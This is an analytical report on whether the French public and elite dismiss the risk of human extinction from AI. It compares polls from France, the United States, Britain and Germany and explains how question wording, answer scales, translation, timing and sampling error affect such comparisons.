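# French opinion on AI catastrophe compared with the United States, Britain and Germany

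## The claim about France and what would confirm it

Since 2023 a growing number of AI researchers and company heads have warned that advanced artificial intelligence could destroy humanity. In March of that year the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest experiments, and in May hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement calling for action against the risk of extinction from AI. In November twenty-eight countries, including France, signed a declaration on the dangers of the most capable systems at an international summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the two companies of acting irresponsibly. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that at about the same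 time a senior safety researcher at one of the largest laboratories put the odds of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten.

France has a reputation for dismissing warnings of AI catastrophe. The head of its best-known AI company calls them a distraction, and its government hosted a summit in February 2025 that gave them little room. At least one poll conflicts with this reputation. In September 2026 the polling company Public First asked adults in six countries whether AI could destroy humanity, rather than whether AI worried them in general. *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité* (Loupia, 2026), published on the technology site Clubic, reports that 62.3 per cent of French respondents saw at least a moderate risk. If that figure holds up, the claim about the French as a people is either wrong or must be limited to a narrower group.

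### Who says it, and of whom

The claim is easiest to find in print when it is about the French state. In *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pouget (2024) wrote that France had signed the international declarations on grave threats from AI and had "downplayed those risks at the same time". His main evidence was a report in which a government-appointed commission treated the risks largely as hype and hinted that dominant firms, most of them American, stood to gain from rules inspired by such fears. Pouget did not say the same of the French public. He warned French leaders that they had "public and expert opinion to contend with", and that both supported caution.

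A mid-2024 post on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, starts from the same impression. *Introduction to French AI Policy* tries to explain why the French government "seemed dismissive of potential AI risks" to people at AI governance events. The writer, who had been working with that government since January, argues that other countries also have sceptics of catastrophic risk, but that France lacked prominent people raising the alarm. National temperament plays no part in the explanation. The writer puts the whole French AI safety community at about twenty people.

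The broadest wording comes from a headline. In December 2026 Atlantico, a French opinion site, introduced an analysis by two AI consultants, Gaven and Solignac (2026), *L'IA nous mène-t-elle à une prospérité sans précédent ou une ruine absolue ?*, by saying that "no one in France takes an interest" in whether AI leads to abundance or to a loss of control, a question raised by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. But Atlantico's summary is about the 2027 presidential campaign, in which candidates talk about budgets and sovereignty and don't discuss AI's larger consequences. Gabriel Attal, a former prime minister and one of those candidates, made a similar complaint in November because he wanted more talk of productivity and wages. He called the small place of AI in the campaign "sidérant" (staggering), according to Boursorama's *Attal juge "sidérant" le peu de place de l'IA dans la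 présidentielle* (2026). The fact that politicians ignore AI does not mean they have rejected a warning about extinction.

So it is harder to find a named author who makes the claim about all the French than one who makes it about their government. Much of the reputation comes instead from French people who dismiss the risk themselves but make no claim about their compatriots. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the Paris company Mistral AI, told *Le Monde* and the radio station France Inter in February 2026 that warnings of catastrophe were mostly a diversion and that extreme risks remained science fiction. He said the real danger was the influence that a few American companies were gaining over how people think and vote. Ta Nea's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη θα καθορίζει τον τρόπο που ψηφίζουμε* (2026) reported his remarks in Greece alongside the views of Yann LeCun, a French researcher and Meta's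 former chief AI scientist. LeCun has called existential-risk claims complete nonsense and thinks they can serve as a pretext for rules that favour companies that are already dominant.

Some on the French left make a similar argument. *Pourquoi l'IA ne va pas tous nous tuer d'ici 10 ans* (2026), by the journalist Clément Pouré, appeared in October 2026 in NVO, the magazine of the CGT, one of France's largest trade union confederations. Its headline promises to explain why AI will not kill everyone within ten years and why technology bosses want people to be afraid, and its introduction presents that fear as a way for the industry to steer regulation. The overlap is interesting because a union journalist and a start-up chief executive agree on very little else. But both are examples of French commentary that editors chose, so they don't show how widely the French public holds this view.

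The same goes for *10% de chances d'être tous éliminés de la surface de la planète* ("10% chance of us all being wiped off the face of the planet"; Alexandre, Clech and colleagues, 2026), a round table that Atlantico held on 10 September 2026. Its participants were a surgeon turned entrepreneur, a researcher associated with Sciences Po, a specialist in cyber politics, an economist and an AI engineer. The editors asked them about the loss of human control as an open question. The round table shows what Atlantico thought worth discussing that week, but not what share of French adults would agree with the five invited speakers.

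The same method would be unreliable for the United States. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from a leading Washington think tank, dismisses the existential threat as "nonsense with no basis in fact", and Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris* welcomed the Paris summit as a chance to marginalise the subject for good. Few readers would conclude from these two pieces that Americans in general are unworried. It is also easy to find French quotations that point the other way. In a television debate in October 2026, David Cormand, a Green member of the European Parliament, spoke of "an existential risk for our civilisation and our democracy", as Poussart (2026) reported in *il y a un risque existentiel pour notre civilisation et notre démocratie* for the broadcaster Public Sénat. His phrase is broader than extinction, since it includes the loss of democracy.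 Generalisations about national character conflict too. La Tribune's *Faut-il arrêter l'intelligence artificielle avant qu'il ne soit trop tard ?*, an opinion piece that followed the 2023 pause letter, described France as markedly conservative about technology and cited resistance to smart electricity meters and 5G as proof.

The familiar French examples are also not independent of one another. Mensch and LeCun both sat on the government's commission. Anne Bouverot, who co-chaired it, went on to organise the Paris summit, where, according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, the opening address told delegates that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. The commission's report, the summit and an interview with Mensch therefore all come from one small circle of people. *Counter Expertise to the AI Commission Report*, a critical reply, attributes the report's failings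 mostly to the commission's membership, which it says had no AI safety experts, many industry representatives and major conflicts of interest. That criticism concerns people appointed by a prime minister, and it doesn't show what everyone else in France thinks.

### Three claims that evidence can test

The claim that the French dismiss the risk of human extinction from AI combines a claim about the public, a claim about the elite and a claim about geography. Each needs its own evidence, and it helps to decide what would count as evidence before looking at any results.

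The claim about the public is that French adults are less worried about extinction than adults elsewhere. Testing it requires one pollster to ask people in several countries the same question, with the same answer scale, over the same days. The claim gains support if the share of French respondents who see a serious risk is lower than both the American and the British shares by at least five points, and if more than one pollster finds such a gap. Five points is a reasonable minimum because, with about 1,000 respondents in each country, chance alone can produce a gap of about four points between two publics with the same views. A French share equal to or higher than the American and British shares would refute the claim.

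To show that the French are more dismissive of the risk, a survey would have to find that they choose answers at the bottom of the scale, such as "no risk", more often than others do. Finding that fewer of them report worry is not enough, because more of them may be undecided and answer "don't know" or pick a neutral middle option.

The claim about the elite is that French scientists, executives and politicians are less willing than their foreign counterparts to endorse warnings. The evidence for this is signatures on risk statements, which are short public texts that warn of severe harm from AI or call for limits on it. Because the United States has far more AI researchers than France, countries should be compared by signature rate, the number of signatories divided by a stated base such as the population or the number of AI researchers. A French rate well below the British and German ones,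 on the same base and across several statements, would support the claim, and a similar rate would refute it.

Even a low signing rate should be interpreted carefully, since people may not have signed because nobody asked them. The LessWrong post says few people present the safety case in France, so many French scientists may never have received an invitation. Open refusals are better evidence of unwillingness than silence is. There have been some in France, including Mistral's rejection of a pause, but there have also been French signatories.

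The geographic claim is that any difference is specific to France rather than shared across continental Europe. It gains support if France differs from Germany in the same direction as it differs from the United States and Britain. If Germans are at least as sceptical as the French, the claim fails, and the apparent French trait belongs to a larger region. The test applies separately to publics and elites, and is meaningful only where France differs from the English-speaking countries.

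There are already reasons to suspect a regional pattern. Social Europe's *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* places the main divide between English-speaking countries and the continent, and its explanations are not specific to France: Europe does not lead the race to build the most advanced systems, the job losses that people blame on AI have not yet begun there, and data centres have provoked less local anger. The article is about AI's effects on society in general, so the pattern may not hold for opinion on extinction. Semafor's *Europe should build AI*, an opinion column from July 2026, likewise says that "some Europeans" suspect talk of catastrophe is a way of selling software. Mensch and NVO argue something similar, but the column does not treat it as a French idea.

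An invented country with ten million adults and 500 academic AI researchers shows how one of the three claims can be true while another is false. A pollster asks the extinction question there and in a neighbouring country, and 65 per cent of adults in each see a real risk. When a risk statement circulates, 10 of the 500 researchers in the invented country sign it (2 per cent), compared with 50 of 500 in the neighbouring country (10 per cent). A foreign journalist then attends a conference in the invented country, interviews a minister and two company founders who dismiss the risk, and wrongly reports that the nation is unconcerned about extinction, when most of its adults see a real risk.

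This invented country is not paradoxical. Answering a questionnaire takes a citizen a few minutes and commits them to nothing, whereas a researcher who signs a statement can lose standing among colleagues, and a founder who signs may be accepting limits on the company's own product. The public may also hear the warnings through foreign news, while journalists mostly call local people for comment. If we add a second neighbour where researchers also sign at a rate of 2 per cent, the invented country's elite is as reluctant as before, but we can no longer call that reluctance a national peculiarity.

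### The pollsters and how they find respondents

Seven organisations supply most of the surveys that bear on these claims:

- Ifop, which dates from 1938, is the oldest polling company in France.
- Ipsos, a market research group with its headquarters in Paris, can put the same questionnaire to people in dozens of countries.
- YouGov is a British company that recruits and runs its own online panels.
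- Public First is a British company that combines polling with policy research.
- Elabe is a French pollster. Its June 2026 study of AI drew on 1,503 adults in metropolitan France, as 罗 (2026), in *法国调查显示公众对人工智能态度分化明显*, reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua.
- Cluster17, also French, sorts voters into groups according to their attitudes on divisive issues.
- The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan institute in Washington, chooses its own questions. Its latest international survey on AI reached more than 42,000 people in 36 countries between February and May 2026, according to Le Café du Geek's *IA et robots au quotidien* (2026).

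Unlike Pew, the other pollsters in that list mostly work for clients, often news organisations. Politico paid for the six-country poll by Public First, an independent firm according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, and YouGov questioned 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News in October 2025. Ifop carried out a study on AI in March 2026 for a company, Converteo, which sells data and AI consulting services. Public bodies such as Arcep, the French telecommunications regulator, fund regular surveys of digital habits. CeSIA, the French centre for AI safety, which campaigns on the issue, hired the pollster OpinionWay and published the results in *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA*. Clients have a say in which questions are asked, and they choose which result becomes the headline. This does not make a poll false, even when the client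 has a stake in the answer, because the pollster still finds the respondents and counts the replies.

Most of these companies find their respondents through an online panel, a standing pool of people who have agreed to answer questionnaires, usually in return for points or vouchers. From the panel the pollster builds a quota sample, using official statistics on the adult population to set a target for each trait it wants to match, typically age, sex, region and, in France, occupation. If women over 65 make up 15 per cent of adults, a sample of 1,000 needs 150 of them. The pollster sends out invitations and turns people away once their category is full. Small mismatches usually remain, and the pollster corrects them by weighting, so that each reply from an underrepresented group counts for slightly more than one.

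For a random sample, the pollster draws names, addresses or telephone numbers by lot, so that every adult has a known chance of selection. This makes it possible to calculate the margin of error, the range within which a percentage would vary from one such draw to the next. Pew has generally used random samples for its international surveys, by telephone or face to face. A quota sample is not drawn by lot, so it relies on the assumption that a 70-year-old woman who fills in online questionnaires thinks like one who does not. That is roughly true on many subjects but more doubtful on AI, because an online panel leaves out people who are never online, and people who have not used a chatbot may judge the technology differently from those who have. The resulting bias matters less in a comparison between countries, provided that the panels are skewed similarly in each. If the French and British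 panels both overstate a percentage by three points, the gap between the two countries is unaffected.

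## How wording, sampling and timing change the answer

If every country's panel is skewed in the same way, the skew cancels out when countries are compared, but a difference between the questions does not. Between April and August 2023, pollsters published figures of 9 per cent, 46 per cent, 61 per cent and about 75 per cent for the share of Americans who thought AI might destroy humanity or threaten its future. The figures differed this much because the pollsters had asked about different things, not because opinion swung that far in five months. Someone could therefore have made the French look complacent or panicky by choosing which American figure to compare them with.

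### The American and British record

Pollsters rarely repeat a question about AI. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that most surveys are snapshots, and it uses YouGov data for trends. YouGov also has the longest series on extinction, which starts with *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023). That April, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults whether they were very, somewhat, not very or not at all concerned that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth", or not sure. Those very or somewhat concerned made up 46 per cent. YouGov ran a revised version within days and got 46 per cent again.

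The figure then fell from 43 per cent in YouGov's November 2023 wave to 39 per cent in YouGov (2024) and 36 per cent at the end of 2024, in a wave that MarketingProfs covered. YouGov found 37 per cent in March 2025. The figure was back at 43 per cent three months later, according to YouGov (2025), and was 45 per cent at the start of April 2026, according to YouGov (2026).

Other questions have been asked over shorter periods. Slashdot's *AI Threatens Humanity's Future, 61% of Americans Say* quotes a Reuters report on a May 2023 Ipsos poll. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, asked Americans how likely AI was to cause extinction within ten years and within fifty. In 2024 it asked Britons to name likely causes of extinction without showing them a list, whereas YouGov (2025) gave Americans a list that included AI. YouGov has also asked its question with "a technology" in place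 of "AI". Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) presents a poll of registered voters by the magazine The Argument.

Quotation marks in the table enclose the pollster's own words. Rows marked "history" are from before 2025. They help show how the question asked affects the answers, but are too old to describe opinion today.

| Date | Pollster | Question | Sample | Result |
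|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 (history) | YouGov | How concerned respondents are that AI will cause "the end of the human race on Earth" | 20,810 US adults | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| 7–11 April 2023 (history) | YouGov | Much the same, but only for people who did not call it impossible | 1,000 US adult citizens | 46% concerned |
| April 2023 (history) | Rethink Priorities | How likely AI is to cause human extinction in the next 10 years, and in the next 50 | 2,444 US adults | 9% (10 years) and 22% (50 years) say at least moderately likely |
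| May 2023 (history) | Ipsos for Reuters, via Slashdot | Whether AI poses risks to humanity | Americans | 61% yes, 22% no, 17% unsure |
| 20 November 2023 (history) | YouGov | "the end of the human race on Earth" | 1,989 US adults | 43% concerned |
| 31 July–2 August 2024 (history) | Rethink Priorities | Three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years", no list | 1,452 British adults | 9% name AI |
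| 27 November–3 December 2024 (history) | YouGov, via MarketingProfs | "the end of the human race on Earth" | 1,110 US adults | 36% concerned |
| 5–7 March 2025 | YouGov | "the end of the human race on Earth" | 1,132 US adult citizens | 37% concerned |
| 27–30 June 2025 | YouGov | "the end of the human race on Earth" | 1,112 US adult citizens | 43% concerned |
| 14–16 August 2025 | YouGov | Up to three items from a list as "the most likely to cause human extinction" | 1,128 US adult citizens | 16% pick robots or AI |
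| 18 February–1 March 2026 | YouGov | As for AI, but about "a technology" | 2,177 US adult citizens | 41% concerned |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | YouGov | "the end of the human race on Earth" | 1,099 US adult citizens | 45% concerned |
| 29 May–3 June 2026 | The Argument, reported by Jain | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 3,008 registered voters | 27% say likely |

### Concern, possibility and probability

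Rethink Priorities, which published its poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, objected to YouGov's wording because respondents who say they are "concerned" may be reporting how probable they think extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand could honestly answer "very concerned" because the outcome would be terrible. Rethink Priorities therefore asked about worry and likelihood separately. It estimated that 72 per cent of American adults worried little or not at all in daily life about the negative effects of AI, and that 9 per cent thought extinction at least moderately likely within ten years.

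The objection is sound, but it explains less of the gap than it seems to. YouGov asked both questions in its poll of 7–11 April 2023, and 44 per cent of respondents said it was at least somewhat likely that AI would end humanity, while 46 per cent were concerned that it would. The choice between "likely" and "concerned" therefore made little difference for AI, though it made a large one for an act of God, which 62 per cent thought likely to wipe out humanity and only 42 per cent were concerned about.

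More people agree with a survey statement when its verbs are weaker. WIOD's *Poll* (2023), an American radio station's news item, covers a YouGov survey of registered voters in which 75 per cent of Democrats and 78 per cent of Republicans said AI could someday pose a threat to the existence of the human race. People can agree with that even if they think the threat is unlikely. The 61 per cent from Ipsos is ambiguous in another way. Reuters described these respondents both as seeing risks to humanity and as believing that AI could threaten civilisation. Civilisation could collapse and leave many survivors, so neither phrase makes this strictly a question about extinction.

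Polls that use the same word, "likely", can still produce very different figures, such as 44 per cent in YouGov's 2023 poll and 27 per cent in The Argument's 2026 poll. YouGov first asked about the end of humanity in general, then asked respondents to rate nine possible causes of it, which may have made extinction seem more plausible. The two polls also sampled different populations three years apart. The totals don't show how much each difference contributed to the gap.

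In Jain's figures, only 6 per cent of those voters named AI as one of their two top issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high. A high figure on an extinction question therefore does not mean that people in America or France think about extinction often.

Respondents can also agree with statements that seem to conflict. Android Central (2025) covered the Yahoo and YouGov poll of October 2025 as proof that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity. In the same poll, 61 per cent said it was somewhat or very likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. The two beliefs are compatible, since a less intelligent system could still help to start a war. But the overlap suggests that people judged each scenario separately and that many were willing to call several likely. The percentages from such a set of questions are not forecasts that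 should add up to 100 per cent.

The newest British question, YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human life* (2026), dated 10 September, uses another wording, offering a choice between a "realistic or unrealistic prospect". Someone who gives extinction a 5 per cent chance might well call it realistic but would hardly call it likely. Comparing this question with YouGov's American one would therefore reveal little about Britons and Americans, even though YouGov wrote both.

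### Prompts, lists and time limits

A question that names AI suggests the idea to people who might never have thought of it. The British poll by Rethink Priorities asked respondents to type three causes of extinction into blank boxes, so it measures how many think of AI unaided. A language model sorted the replies into categories, and the researchers checked the sorting by hand. Of the respondents, 58 per cent named climate change, 42 per cent nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, 37 per cent pandemics and 9 per cent AI. In an earlier YouGov poll, from 2023, about 17 per cent of Britons picked AI or robots from a list that allowed up to three choices.

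The list had a stronger effect than those two numbers suggest. Most people in the open-ended poll gave three answers, while the average respondent to YouGov's list chose about two, which should have lowered the score of every item. Climate change did score lower on the list, at 38 per cent, but AI scored higher. Rethink Priorities suggests either that people may not think of AI by themselves but find it plausible once they see it, or that they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly.

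A list also makes people choose between AI and other dangers. In August 2025, when Americans could choose only three, 55 per cent picked nuclear war and 16 per cent picked AI. That is consistent with the 43 per cent who had said in June that they were concerned about AI, because people can worry about more than three dangers. Allowing fewer choices lowers the share further. When Rethink Priorities let Americans choose a single most likely cause in 2023, 4 per cent chose AI. YouGov found that between 9 and 16 per cent of people in each Western country it surveyed put AI among their top three. Figures like these show that the public fears nuclear war more than AI, not that it dismisses the risk, as commentators sometimes claim.

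Naming any specific danger raises worry. In April 2023, before YouGov mentioned any causes, 43 per cent of Americans said they were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. Later in the same questionnaire, 66 per cent were concerned about nuclear weapons causing it. Extinction by nuclear war is one way the human race could end, so the second figure should not be higher than the first. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy, in which a detailed story seems more probable than the general event that contains it.

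Shorter time limits lower the figures. When Rethink Priorities shortened the period from fifty years to ten, the share of Americans who thought extinction by AI at least moderately likely fell from 22 to 9 per cent. YouGov's 44 per cent came from a question with no time limit, so some respondents may have been thinking of a distant century. Similarly, 18 per cent of Americans thought extinction from any cause at least somewhat likely in the next decade, and 51 per cent in the next millennium.

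Earlier questions in a poll can also affect the answer, although there is little sign of that here. In the poll of 3 April 2023, the extinction question followed one about AI overtaking human intelligence and another that quoted the 2023 pause letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics thought this had primed people, so YouGov dropped the question about intelligence, moved the letter later and first let respondents say that extinction by AI was impossible, which 10 per cent did. The total stayed at 46 per cent.

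### Middle options and the undecided

The answer scale affects how people with no firm view are counted. YouGov's American question has no neutral middle option, so they can choose "not sure", as 13 per cent of respondents did in April 2023, 11 per cent in November and 18 per cent in April 2026. Between the first and last of these polls, the share of concerned Americans fell from 46 to 45 per cent and the unconcerned share from 40 to 38 per cent. Among those who gave an opinion, concern was about 53 per cent in April 2023 and 54 per cent in April 2026. A gap in concern between two countries could likewise come entirely from a difference in their undecided shares.

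Counting a middle option can also add undecided people to one side's total. Public First's six-country poll offered "moderate risk" as an answer, and the French total of 62.3 per cent that Loupia reported includes the 26.6 per cent who chose it. Some of them probably see a moderate risk, while others may have wanted a safe middle answer. Without them the French total would be 35.7 per cent. Both totals are accurate, and either can be used to compare countries if the same answers are added up in each.

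The response scale seems to affect answers on whether AI will do more good or harm. Monmouth University found that 46 per cent of Americans expected equal amounts of each, 9 per cent more good and 41 per cent more harm. Rethink Priorities offered more gradations on either side and found 19 per cent in the middle, 48 per cent expecting more good and 31 per cent more harm. The scale may not fully explain the difference. Monmouth also described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which might frighten people, and its sample was smaller.

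### Translation

A poll across these countries depends on translation, and no translation is exact. "Concerned" has no single French equivalent. "Inquiet" is closer to "worried", "préoccupé" is more sober, and "concerné" looks like the obvious choice but mostly means "affected". The German "besorgt" also leans towards worry. If a translator picks the stronger word, fewer people will say it describes them, and the French or the Germans will look calmer than they are.

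Answer scales raise the same difficulty. In Loupia's account of the Public First poll, the French categories are "modéré", "important" and all but certain, while The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives "moderate", "significant" and "almost certainly" for the Americans. An "important" risk in French is a large one, whereas "significant" in English can mean large or merely worth noticing. A French respondent might choose "modéré" when an American with the same opinion chooses "significant". Since both answers count towards the total for "at least a moderate risk", translation should affect that total less than the separate categories.

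Pollsters can check a translated questionnaire by having another translator turn it back into English without seeing the original. A better test would be to assign bilingual people at random to one language or the other and compare their answers. Without such a test, a small gap between a French figure and an English-language one is weak evidence that opinion differs, and comparing the United States with Britain is safer than comparing either with France.

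### Events in the news

Answers can change over time even when the wording stays the same. In YouGov's series, concern was 46 per cent in April 2023 and 45 per cent in April 2026, but it fell by ten points in between before recovering. A French poll from late 2024 would therefore be a poor match for an American one from 2026, however similar the questions.

Opinion can also move within days. On 3 April 2023, shortly after the pause letter was published, 69 per cent of Americans supported a six-month pause in some AI development. In the poll of 7–11 April, YouGov asked about a third of its respondents the same question, and 61 per cent supported a pause. The novelty may have worn off, though the question also came at a different point in the questionnaire.

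LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* lists some of the warnings that Britons had been hearing by September 2026, including one from the Anthropic safety researcher Evan Hubinger about the odds of AI killing everyone. The pollster Opinium found for LBC that almost one in four Britons had stopped using AI or were using it less because of such warnings. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared after the same run of news. Figures from that month may be a peak, so comparing them with a French poll taken in the spring would be unfair.

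Polling every country on the same days reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the same news reaches different countries in different forms. Public First was still interviewing on 14 September when, as Loupia notes, Donald Trump dismissed the extinction risk as a hoax. That may have affected American answers more than French ones. The political split in the United States has widened. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who are concerned rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. A change in the American average can therefore come almost entirely from one political camp.

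### When a gap between two percentages is real

Suppose that two polls pass all these tests and still differ. The gap might be chance. If a pollster draws two random samples, the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of the gap that chance alone produces, is

SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two percentages written as decimals, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of respondents. Each term under the root measures how much one poll's result would vary if the pollster repeated it. The terms are added because the samples are independent and their errors can go in opposite directions.

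Take 62 per cent in one country and 55 per cent in another, with 2,000 respondents in each:

- 0.62 × 0.38 / 2,000 = 0.000118
- 0.55 × 0.45 / 2,000 = 0.000124
- The sum is 0.000242, and its square root is about 0.0155, or roughly 1.6 percentage points.

If the two populations held the same views, 95 out of 100 pairs of samples would show a gap smaller than 1.96 standard errors, which is about 3 points here. A gap of 7 points is far outside that range, so chance is a poor explanation for it, but chance could easily produce a gap of 2 points.

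Checking whether two margins of error overlap, as readers often do, is too strict a test of whether two results differ. If each percentage comes from 2,000 respondents, its margin is about 2.2 points, so the ranges around 62 and 58 per cent overlap slightly. But the gap between them is 4 points, and chance alone would usually produce a gap of no more than 3.

A gap between small groups must be much larger than one between large groups before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. In April 2023 YouGov split 1,000 respondents among three versions of its question about an AI pause, one with no arguments, one with supporters' arguments and one with both sides'. Support was 57, 61 and 60 per cent, and YouGov concluded that wording had little effect. But with roughly 333 people in each group, chance can easily produce a gap of 7 points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Results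 for young French women or for the voters of one party have the same problem.

Picking out the most striking comparison can also mislead. Six countries make fifteen pairs. Even if all six publics held identical views, a few such polls would be enough to produce a pair whose gap passed the 95 per cent test by chance. A claim made before the results were known, for instance that the French worry less than the Americans and the British, deserves more trust than a contrast noticed afterwards.

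### Why an online panel adds uncertainty

The usual margin-of-error formula assumes that the pollster drew people at random and counted each of them equally. Online pollsters do neither. In YouGov's American poll of spring 2026, the weights ran from 0.051 to 5.017, so one respondent's answer counted almost a hundred times as much as another's. To account for unequal weights that average one, a common approximation multiplies the variance by one plus the square of the weights' standard deviation, a factor called the design effect. YouGov reports a standard deviation of 0.809, which gives 1 + 0.65 = 1.65. Its 1,099 respondents therefore give about as much precision as 665 equally weighted ones, and the margin of error rises from 3.0 to 3.8 points, the figure that YouGov publishes.

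Weighting widens the margin of error even in a panel recruited at random. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) reports a design effect of 1.67 for 1,320 American adults, and a margin of error of 3.48 points, where the formula for a simple random sample would give 2.7.

If the French and British polls have similar weights, the gap between two samples of 2,000 must be about 4 points, rather than about 3, for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Between two samples of 1,000, it must be about 5.5 points. The rise in American concern from 36 per cent in December 2024 to 43 per cent in June 2025 is probably real, since chance would seldom produce a change of more than 5 points. The difference between "a technology" (41 per cent) and AI (45 per cent) in early 2026 could be due to chance.

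Weighting can correct a sample only for traits the pollster measures, and pollsters seldom measure chatbot use. In YouGov's poll of 7–11 April 2023, 63 per cent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, against 37 per cent of those who never used them. A panel with ten points too many frequent users and ten points too few people who never use AI would overstate concern by 2.6 points.

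Surveying more people would not correct bias in a polling panel. For the 20,810 Americans surveyed in April 2023, the simple formula gives a margin of error of only 0.7 points, much smaller than a bias of 2.6 points. If the British panel had this bias and the French panel did not, two publics that agree would appear to differ by 2.6 points. Chance adds further error, so even a 7-point gap between samples of 2,000 would only narrowly exceed the combined error. Statistical formulas cannot measure panel bias, so the best protection against it is agreement between pollsters that use different panels.

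### A checklist for comparing two figures

- **Subject.** Both questions ask whether AI could end or destroy humanity. "Risks to humanity" and "a threat to civilisation" are broader.
- **Verb.** Both ask about concern, or both about likelihood, or both about bare possibility.
- **Horizon.** Both set the same time limit, or neither sets one.
- **Format.** Both name AI or neither does. If there is a list, it has the same items and allows the same number of choices.
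- **Scale.** The totals add up the same answers, including any middle category, and the undecided share is visible. Claims that a public dismisses the risk rest on the bottom of the scale.
- **Translation.** The gap holds for the combined total and does not depend on one adjective such as "significant".
- **Dates.** Interviews took place in the same days, or at least with no burst of AI news between them.
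- **Sample.** Both polls cover the same kind of population, such as all adults or registered voters, and find respondents in similar ways.
- **Size of the gap.** With weighted online samples it exceeds about 4 points for 2,000 respondents per country, or 5.5 points for 1,000. Subgroups need more.
- **Repetition.** A second pollster, with its own panel, finds a gap in the same direction.

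## The same extinction question in six countries

Public First's September 2026 poll for Politico meets most of the conditions on that checklist. From 13 to 15 September, the company surveyed 2,094 adults in France, 2,064 in the United States and more than 2,000 each in Canada, the UK, Germany and Spain, all online. The poll provides the same-question comparison needed to support the claim about the French public, although translation and differences between the national panels could still distort any gap between countries.

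The French answered the extinction question almost exactly as the Americans did, and they saw more danger than the Germans did. On another question, they were much less willing than the British and the Canadians to accept their country falling behind in AI for the sake of safety.

Politico published its American results on 16 September and the six-country results about a week later. Press coverage in several languages gives individual figures for France and the United States but mostly ranges for the other four countries. Some entries in the tables below are therefore ranges, and a dash marks a figure that the coverage left out.

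### Could AI destroy humanity?

Public First asked respondents whether AI would almost certainly destroy humanity or whether the risk was significant, moderate, very low or nonexistent. In each country, between 55 and 65 per cent chose "moderate" or higher, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian-language article. topontiki.gr's *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026), a Greek text that closely follows Politico's article, puts France, the United States, the UK and Canada all at nearly two-thirds. Loupia notes that only the Germans and the Spanish were clearly less likely than the French to see such a risk.

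| Country | Almost certain | Significant | Moderate | At least moderate | No risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17% | 20% | 26% | 63% | – |
| France | 12.2% | 23.5% | 26.6% | 62.3% | 6.3% |
| UK | – | – | – | nearly two-thirds, at most 65% | – |
| Canada | – | – | – | nearly two-thirds, at most 65% | – |
| Germany | – | – | – | clearly below France, at least 55% | – |
| Spain | – | – | – | clearly below France, at least 55% | – |
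| Six-country average | 12% | – | 25.8% | – | – |

The stated margin of error, 2.2 points, appears not to account for weighting. The table below accounts for it by assuming that Public First's weights vary about as much as YouGov's did in its American poll of spring 2026. The right-hand column shows the largest gap that chance would usually produce between two countries whose publics hold the same views.

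| Comparison | France | Other country | Gap | Usual limit of chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least moderate, United States | 62.3% | 63% | 0.7 points | 3.8 points |
| At least moderate, UK | 62.3% | 65% at most | 2.7 points at most | 3.8 points |
| At least moderate, Germany (lowest possible figure) | 62.3% | 55% | 7.3 points | 3.9 points |
| Almost certain or significant, United States | 35.7% | 37% | 1.3 points | 3.8 points |
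| Almost certain, United States | 12.2% | 17% | 4.8 points | 2.8 points |

To support the claim that the French public is less worried, the French share had to be at least five points below both the American and British shares. It was 0.7 points below the American share and at most about 3 points below the British one, and chance could easily produce either gap. The three publics could still differ. Allowing for chance, the true French share could be anywhere from 4.5 points below the American one to 3 points above it. If the British total was 65 per cent, the true French share could also be five points below the British one, though this is unlikely.

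Germany's position is less certain because it is unclear from the coverage whether the 55 per cent at the bottom of the range was German or Spanish. If it was German, the French lead is nearly twice as large as chance would usually produce, and the lead would still be too large for chance if the German figure were as high as about 58 per cent. Loupia's "nettement" (clearly) suggests that it wasn't much higher, so the Germans probably worry less than the French. This is the reverse of the pattern expected from the geographic claim. Social Europe drew a line between English-speaking countries and the continent for attitudes to AI in general, but on this question France would fall on the English-speaking side.

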